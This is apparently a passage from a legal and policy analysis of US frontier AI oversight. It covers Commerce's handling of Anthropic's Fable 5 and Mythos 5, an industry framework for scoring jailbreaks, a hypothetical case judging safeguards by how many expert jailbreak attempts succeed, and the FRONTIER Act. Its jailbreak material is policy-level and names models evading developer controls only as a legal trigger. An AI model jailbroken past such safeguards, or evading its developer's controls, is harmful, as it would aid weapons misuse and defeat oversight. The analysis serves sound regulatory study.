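One plausible reason to treat Fable 5 differently is that it runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. A small gap in its safeguards might lead to a larger one, and weaker models have less dangerous capabilities to expose if their safeguards fail. The government also says Anthropic refused to act when asked. But if either reason was decisive, Commerce never said so in a form another developer could rely on. Some observers instead suspected a political motive, since the administration was already fighting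 Anthropic over the Pentagon designation. A published criterion would have made that suspicion easier to test.

Anthropic objected to the standard it thought Commerce was using. In its statement of 12 June, the company warned that the standard would essentially stop all new releases if the government applied it to everyone (summarised in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, ypyl, 2026). That would follow if the standard were "no known way past the safeguards", because Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. The clearance suggests that Commerce did not require anything that strict, since the improved classifier still missed a small share of attempts.

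The companies have started to draft a more usable standard themselves. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are working on a framework that would score a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
4. How easily can somebody find the technique?

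These are sensible questions, but Anthropic has an interest in the answers. By its account, the technique that led to the shutdown would score low on the first question because weaker public models could do the same things. If the government adopted the framework, it might therefore have to concede that it overreacted in June. In its June post, Anthropic called the framework a work in progress and said it hoped to develop a wider, voluntary security and evaluation standard with the government.

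Commerce could have published a general control instead. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could still identify the technical features that worry it and list them in a holding category for newly controlled items, so every developer would know the threshold. Anthropic also wanted strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases, but he told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

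As of mid-July 2026, the Anthropic letters appear to be the only publicly known letters to a developer about access to its models. BIS issues such letters privately, so this is weak evidence that Commerce sent no others. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the hearing that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing rules that apply to everyone. If Commerce settled on a consistent standard through a series of such letters, each developer might know only the part that concerned its own model.

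## A worked example of the first approval of a frontier AI safety case

Commerce cleared Anthropic's models in June 2026 without telling other developers what they would have to show. An agency working under an ordinary licensing law would probably give fuller reasons, and its wording would largely determine how broadly its first approval applied. A hypothetical case with two developers illustrates the differences.

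### Two applications to the same agency

In this invented case, Congress has forbidden the release of any frontier model until an agency finds it "safe enough". The law has no provision on public comment and, unlike the export control statute, leaves the Administrative Procedure Act fully in force.

Developer A applies first. It claims that its model, used through A's own website, will not give untrained people meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The agency's experts make 1,000 attempts to get such help, and A's safeguards stop 990 of them. The agency approves A's safety case, and A starts selling the model. Four months later Developer B makes the same claim about its own model. The experts make another 1,000 attempts, and B's safeguards stop 970.

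Thirty attempts got past B's safeguards and only ten got past A's, although the scores look close. If the attempts were independent, a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to say whether the gap matters, because thirty vague answers from a model that knows little biology may be less dangerous than ten complete ones from a model that knows a lot.

What happens to B depends on what the agency wrote when it approved A. The likelihoods in this table are rough guesses, since no court has reviewed an approval of this kind.

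| What the agency wrote about A | What happens to B | Closest earlier case | Would a court object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's safeguards are adequate on this record | The agency has to decide whether 970 is enough | Second Chenery decision, Bell Aerospace | Very unlikely |
| Every developer must stop 99% of attempts, and A did | B fails unless it can change the agency's mind | Brown-Forman | Quite possibly in the Sixth Circuit, probably not elsewhere |
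| A passes, but later applicants must stop 99.5% | B fails | Wyman-Gordon | Probably |
| Training a model to refuse is never an adequate safeguard on its own | B fails whatever its score, if it relies on such training | Safari Club v. Zinke | Very probably |

A has no reason to challenge any of this wording. B will normally have to wait until the agency refuses B approval, and then contest the refusal.

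### Reasons confined to A's record

Suppose the agency writes that ten successes in 1,000 leave an acceptable risk, given A's record of closing abusive accounts and its promise to sell only through its own website. This is ordinary licensing, which the second Chenery decision and Bell Aerospace both allow.

The agency must then decide B's case on its own facts. It never named a minimum score, so 970 might still be enough. It could approve B if the thirty successful attempts produced only textbook material, or refuse if thirty is too many for a model this capable. Either way, it would have to address A's approval, which B's lawyers would cite. If it refused B merely by noting the lower score, B could probably get a court to send the decision back for better reasons, because A's approval does not explain why a lower score is unacceptable.

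The drawback is that B spent months preparing without knowing what score it needed. The staff might even have treated 99% as the minimum all along. B could challenge that under Allentown Mack only if it could prove the staff had done so.

### A 99% threshold that A had already met

To give clearer guidance, the agency may write that every developer must stop at least 99% of expert attempts, and that A met this threshold. B can then see exactly why it failed, and a company still preparing its application knows the threshold it must meet.

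However, the agency did not need to set a minimum to approve A. It only had to decide that stopping 990 attempts was enough, not that stopping 989 would have been too few. The threshold is therefore open to challenge under Brown-Forman, because it hurts B but made no difference to A.

The most vulnerable version would closely resemble Cemex. The agency first finds, on all the evidence, that A's model is safe enough. It then adds a separate part on future applications, which sets the 99% threshold and notes that A meets it. B could repeat Judge McKeague's objection to Cemex, and the agency could adapt Judge Mathis's reply and say that it had applied the threshold to A.

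The agency could protect itself by making the threshold part of its reasons for approving A. If its own staff had recommended refusal because they thought even one successful attempt was too many, the agency would have to explain why ten was tolerable. Saying where the risk becomes intolerable would belong in that explanation. The threshold would then look more like the Labor Board's standard in Alstate, which McKeague accepted. The agency should also give B its full reasons instead of just citing A's approval.

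Outside the Sixth Circuit, and particularly in the Ninth, the threshold is safer.

The threshold also has a flaw that public comment might well have caught. The agency set it at exactly A's score. If A's safeguards really stop 99% of attempts on average, a later developer with equally good safeguards would score below 990 and fail about two times in five, just by chance. The choice of testers could matter even more, because weaker attackers produce a higher score. A percentage means little unless the agency also specifies who makes the attempts and how long they get.

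### A stricter threshold for everyone after A

Perhaps the agency is uneasy about the ten successful attempts but thinks it unfair to refuse A under a standard it had never published. So it approves A and announces that later applicants must stop 99.5% of attempts. The Labor Board did much the same in Excelsior, and in Wyman-Gordon six justices thought the method unlawful.

Developer B fails this standard by a wide margin. A Developer C that stopped 992 attempts would also fail, even though that is two more than A stopped and A's model would stay on sale.

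C has a stronger lawsuit than B. The agency could tell B that 970 is not safe enough under the statute, whatever the threshold. This resembles Justice Fortas's reason for upholding the direct order to Wyman-Gordon, although the agency would have to give that reason in the refusal itself. It would struggle to say the same to C, because it approved A with a lower score. It would need to justify the 99.5% again in C's case and explain why A's approval no longer sets the standard. If it only cited the announcement, a court would probably set the refusal aside.

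Warning later applicants in advance is fair, and the e-cigarette makers would have liked more warning. But an agency that writes a date for future applications into A's approval plainly knows it is making general policy. It could instead publish the 99.5% figure as a proposed rule the day it approves A, and decide any applications that arrive in the meantime on their own facts.

A might even welcome the stricter threshold, because it would slow down A's rivals.

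### A safeguard ruled out for every model

Developer A trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and added a separate filter. In approving A's safety case, the agency writes that refusal training alone is inadequate for any model. Developer B has no filter, so the agency rejects its safety case, and would have done so even if B's model had refused 999 dangerous requests.

This would be the easiest of these approvals to attack. A did not rely on refusal training alone, so the finding did not resolve anything about A. The finding instead commits the agency to refusing applications it has not read, much as the Fish and Wildlife Service committed itself to refusing elephant imports. The agency can point out that it had an application in front of it and the Service did not, but that probably would not be enough to defend the finding, because A's application did not raise the question.

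The agency could get nearly the same result by waiting. B's application does put refusal training in dispute, so the agency can use everything it learned from A's to find that training inadequate for B's model. But if staff had to reject every model without a filter, a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's Vertigo Vapor decision might call the practice a rule, even though each rejection had its own file.

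Even if B won, it would, like the e-cigarette makers, still need an approval before it could sell anything.

### How one approval turns into the usual one

Much of the influence of A's approval would never come before a judge. An official who wants to approve a similar model can cite A, while one who wants to refuse it has to explain how it differs from A. Later approvals would probably cluster around A's level, partly because following A takes officials the least work.

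Developers would encourage this. B's lawyers would start from whatever A had made public, because a safety case laid out like A's gives reviewers fewer reasons to ask questions. They would also copy its gaps. If A's case covered biological weapons thoroughly and hardly mentioned cyberattacks, the next few cases might do the same, even for models much better at hacking than A's.

The agency staff who reviewed A would probably also review B, and they might well turn A's file into a form, like the one FDA reviewers used for e-cigarettes. Such a form can determine the outcome of most cases even if no one decided that it should.

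Outside evaluators could spread A's standard further, because one firm may test several developers' models. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would make the largest developers hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department. Each applicant for a license would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and Commerce could license it only after finding every element adequate. The second applicant would study the first one's plan if it could get a copy. Once Commerce had licensed an evaluator with room for clients, existing developers would have a year to hire one, so the first firm licensed might test several developers' models.

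The bill also gives evaluators a legal reason to follow Commerce's informal advice. A licensed evaluator would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct. As a matter of law, an evaluator that had met its duties and followed Commerce's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill requires public comment for regulations but not for recommendations, so evaluators could find it very hard to ignore even a checklist that Commerce emailed to them without seeking public comment.

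Other parts of the bill discourage copying. Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. In the second case, the evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of scheme, welcomed the bill because competing evaluators would be free to improve their methods. Some no doubt would, but developers choose their evaluators, so competition could also favour whoever runs the easiest test. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules would limit that effect, but evaluators would still have an incentive to make their tests easy.

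Rapid change in the models should make A's approval less useful as a template. If B's next product can plan experiments and run laboratory equipment, a test based on 1,000 typed requests would provide little evidence about its safety, and the agency could easily explain why A's case was different.

A drawback of confidentiality is that companies may have to meet a standard they cannot see. B cannot read A's file, but the agency's staff and anyone who tested A's model have read it and can go on applying the standard in it.

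### Precedents that nobody has published

The Freedom of Information Act restricts this to some extent. Under 5 U.S.C. § 552(a)(2), agencies must make available the final opinions and orders they issue in deciding cases, as well as staff manuals and instructions that affect the public. An agency may use such a document as precedent against a private party only if one of these conditions holds:

- The agency has indexed the document and has published it or otherwise made it available.
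- The party has actual and timely notice of its terms.

Suppose the agency keeps A's approval secret and then refuses B "for the reasons given in A". B can object that the agency may not use A's approval against it. The agency could have avoided this objection by sending B the relevant terms before B finished preparing its case. Attaching them to the refusal would hardly count as timely notice.

The protection has large gaps. It stops the agency from relying on the document, but officials can repeat the same reasons in B's case without mentioning A, and B would find it very hard to prove where they came from. It also doesn't cover precedents that favour a developer. The agency could cite A's secret approval when approving another developer, and a member of the public who thought 99% too low would not be a party with a right to object.

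It is less clear whether the limit on unpublished precedent covers confidential files. Under the same Act, the section containing that limit "does not apply" to trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the agency could argue that the limit doesn't apply to them either. B would answer that the exemption exists to protect secrets, and that the agency can protect them without holding companies to a standard they cannot read. B's reading seems better, and the agency can usually avoid the dispute because the Act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The agency can normally publish a threshold and a description of the testers while keeping the successful attack methods secret.

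The FRONTIER Act would exempt evaluators' assessment reports from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, but developers would have to publish redacted copies. The exemption does not mention Commerce's decisions on evaluators' licences. Those decisions would be orders, so § 552(a)(2) should limit their use as precedent against the next applicant.

### Whether to start case by case

The best argument for deciding cases first is that the agency does not yet know what a good rule would contain. A rule written before A applied might have required developers to stop 99% of typed requests. After a few applications, the agency might realise that what the successful attackers obtained matters much more than how many succeeded.

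Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues (2024) make a general version of this argument in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend starting with high-level principles, closely supervising how developers follow them, and probably moving towards specific rules over time. Specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation depends on assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. A law that sets a "safe enough" standard and leaves the rest to individual approvals is one way to follow this advice in the United States.

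Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful about approval itself. In *An FDA for AI?* they consider schemes in which a company must run experiments before the government will license its product, and find that frontier AI fits them badly in several ways. The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many different parties are involved in building and using a system. Carpenter and Ezell put more hope in learning from other kinds of AI regulation and in better testing methods. The difficulty of defining the product is a particular problem for A and B. An approval works as precedent only if the agency can tell when two products are alike, and it can't do that precisely unless the product is well defined.

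Fathom's answer to such difficulties is to leave the methods to licensed evaluators. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". That is a fair objection to putting a testing method in a statute, but a weaker one to putting it in an agency rule, which the agency can amend. The bill he was praising also relies on agency rules in several places.

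The opposing argument is that the agency may hear only from its own experts and A when it decides A's case. A chooses which danger to discuss, which setting to claim and what evidence to offer. A is also likely to be a large company, because large companies can best afford to go first. If it offers expensive tests it has already run, the agency may come to expect them from smaller rivals too.

The first standard could also be too lax. If A persuades the agency to accept ten successes when five would have been achievable, A and every rival that can now pass have little reason to challenge the standard. Courts will therefore hear challenges to standards that are too strict much more often than to ones that are too lax. Public comment does not solve this problem, since companies write many of the comments, but it lets critics put an objection on the record that the agency has to answer.

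A temporary arrangement can also last a long time. Schuett and colleagues expected regulation to become more specific as regulators learned, and they urged governments to build up regulators' capacity quickly. But the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require an agency to move on to rules, and the Labor Board made hardly any for half a century. A short-staffed agency has the most to gain from reusing A's file. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the many jobs that the bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill's July text creates that position only in its list of definitions.

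Starting with case-by-case decisions makes sense for the first few approvals, and for questions whose answers depend on the model. It is harder to defend for questions the agency could answer before reading any application, such as whether a developer may pick its own testers.

### Who would decide under the bills in Congress

None of the main proposals would require approval before release, so none would produce a first approval exactly like A's. They would still have to divide the work between rules, agency orders and courts:

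| Decision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| What developers' safety plans must contain | Statute, with minimum requirements set by rule | Developers must have safety plans; press accounts do not describe a rulemaking |
| How evaluators test | Minimum requirements by rule; each evaluator's own methods by licence | Evaluators register with Commerce |
| Whether to suspend a dangerous model | Commerce orders it, and a court may review the final order | A court orders it at Commerce's request |

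LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four others, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and that it went to two House committees. Every regulation under the act would have to go through notice and comment. Three sets would be due within 180 days of enactment, covering developers' safety plans, the licensing of evaluators, and which changes to a model or plan count as significant. The FAA took far longer than that to set the criteria for one aircraft, so an office that does not exist yet would probably struggle to meet the deadline.

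The public could comment on the minimum requirements for assessments, but Commerce would judge each evaluator's methods in a licensing decision. An evaluator could introduce a 99% threshold at that stage, as one line in its plan. B would not be a party to the decision, but could look for a different evaluator.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk":

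1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
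4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or capricious. Before that stage, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

The Anthropic dispute lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended at the provisional stage, before any ordinary court review. Other developers would probably still have learned more than they did, because each order must include the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must publish the reasons for rescinding even a provisional order, with redactions where necessary. The main loophole is that the Secretary doesn't have to publish reasons when an order lapses.

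The bill would forbid the government to use any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like Lutnick's might still be allowed, because the reason he gave was diversion to foreign military intelligence.

These terms may change. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service on 19 November, Trahan said she had released a summary of an updated version and that the full text would follow. The July bill had 11 co-sponsors by then, according to Crowell & Moring. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January, and the Democratic majorities that Lau and colleagues describe will then take over both chambers.

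Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that Commerce would have to ask the federal trial court in Washington for a suspension. No other part of the government could do so. The danger would have to be imminent, threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Commerce could not act alone even after finding such a risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that this is an early, private draft.

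Anthropic's preference for a judge is easy to understand after its experience in June. It would also benefit the public, because courts usually publish their reasons and one trial judge's decision does not bind the next. But a judge would see only the emergencies that Commerce brought to court, and would learn little about what makes an ordinary release safe enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

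A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, separates the two tasks more simply. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown in an emergency, and disobeying would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

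### What Congress could add to an approval law

If Congress did require approvals, it could make the agency publish its proposed criteria for A and take comments before deciding, as the FAA did for Joby. A commenter would probably have noticed that a 99% threshold was too close to A's own score. Critics could also have asked for a lower failure rate while the agency could still be persuaded. Taking comments would delay the decision, and A would bear most of that delay for the benefit of companies that applied later. Congress could shorten the delay by allowing 30 days for comments and limiting them to criteria the agency expected to use again. But the agency would still settle privately how A proved that it met the criteria.

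Publishing reasons would be much quicker. The Act does not require an agency to explain an approval, so Congress would have to require it. Congress should also specify what the agency must disclose, such as the number of attempts, the testers' skills and any minimum score. Otherwise officials might make their reasons as vague as possible. B would at least know what standard it had to meet, and § 552(a)(2) would be less of a problem. Outsiders could criticise the standard. However, the agency would not have to consider their criticism, and a detailed approval would be easier to copy.

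A deadline for turning precedents into a rule would address the risk that a temporary standard becomes permanent. Congress could require the agency to propose a rule covering its existing requirements after five approvals or two years, whichever came first. If the agency missed the deadline, someone could sue, and courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unlawfully, but the lawsuit could take longer than the life of a model. Making the precedents lapse if the agency missed the deadline would be more effective. The agency could then no longer refuse approval because a developer had not met a general requirement that it had announced in another developer's case and never proposed as a rule. It would have to justify the requirement anew in each case, which would give officials a good reason to start the rulemaking.

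A hurried rule could fix percentages for models that are no longer sold. The agency could reduce this risk if its first rule settled who may test a model and what they must report, and left the percentages to later decisions.

Published reasons and a deadline would work best together, since the public needs to see the precedents it is commenting on and might never get to comment without a deadline. Taking comment before the first decision is worth the delay mainly when an application raises a new kind of question, as the first model that can run a laboratory would. Even with both measures, B would still lose its first application under a standard it had no part in making. But B, and anyone who thought that A should never have passed, could argue about that standard before the agency applied it to B's next model.
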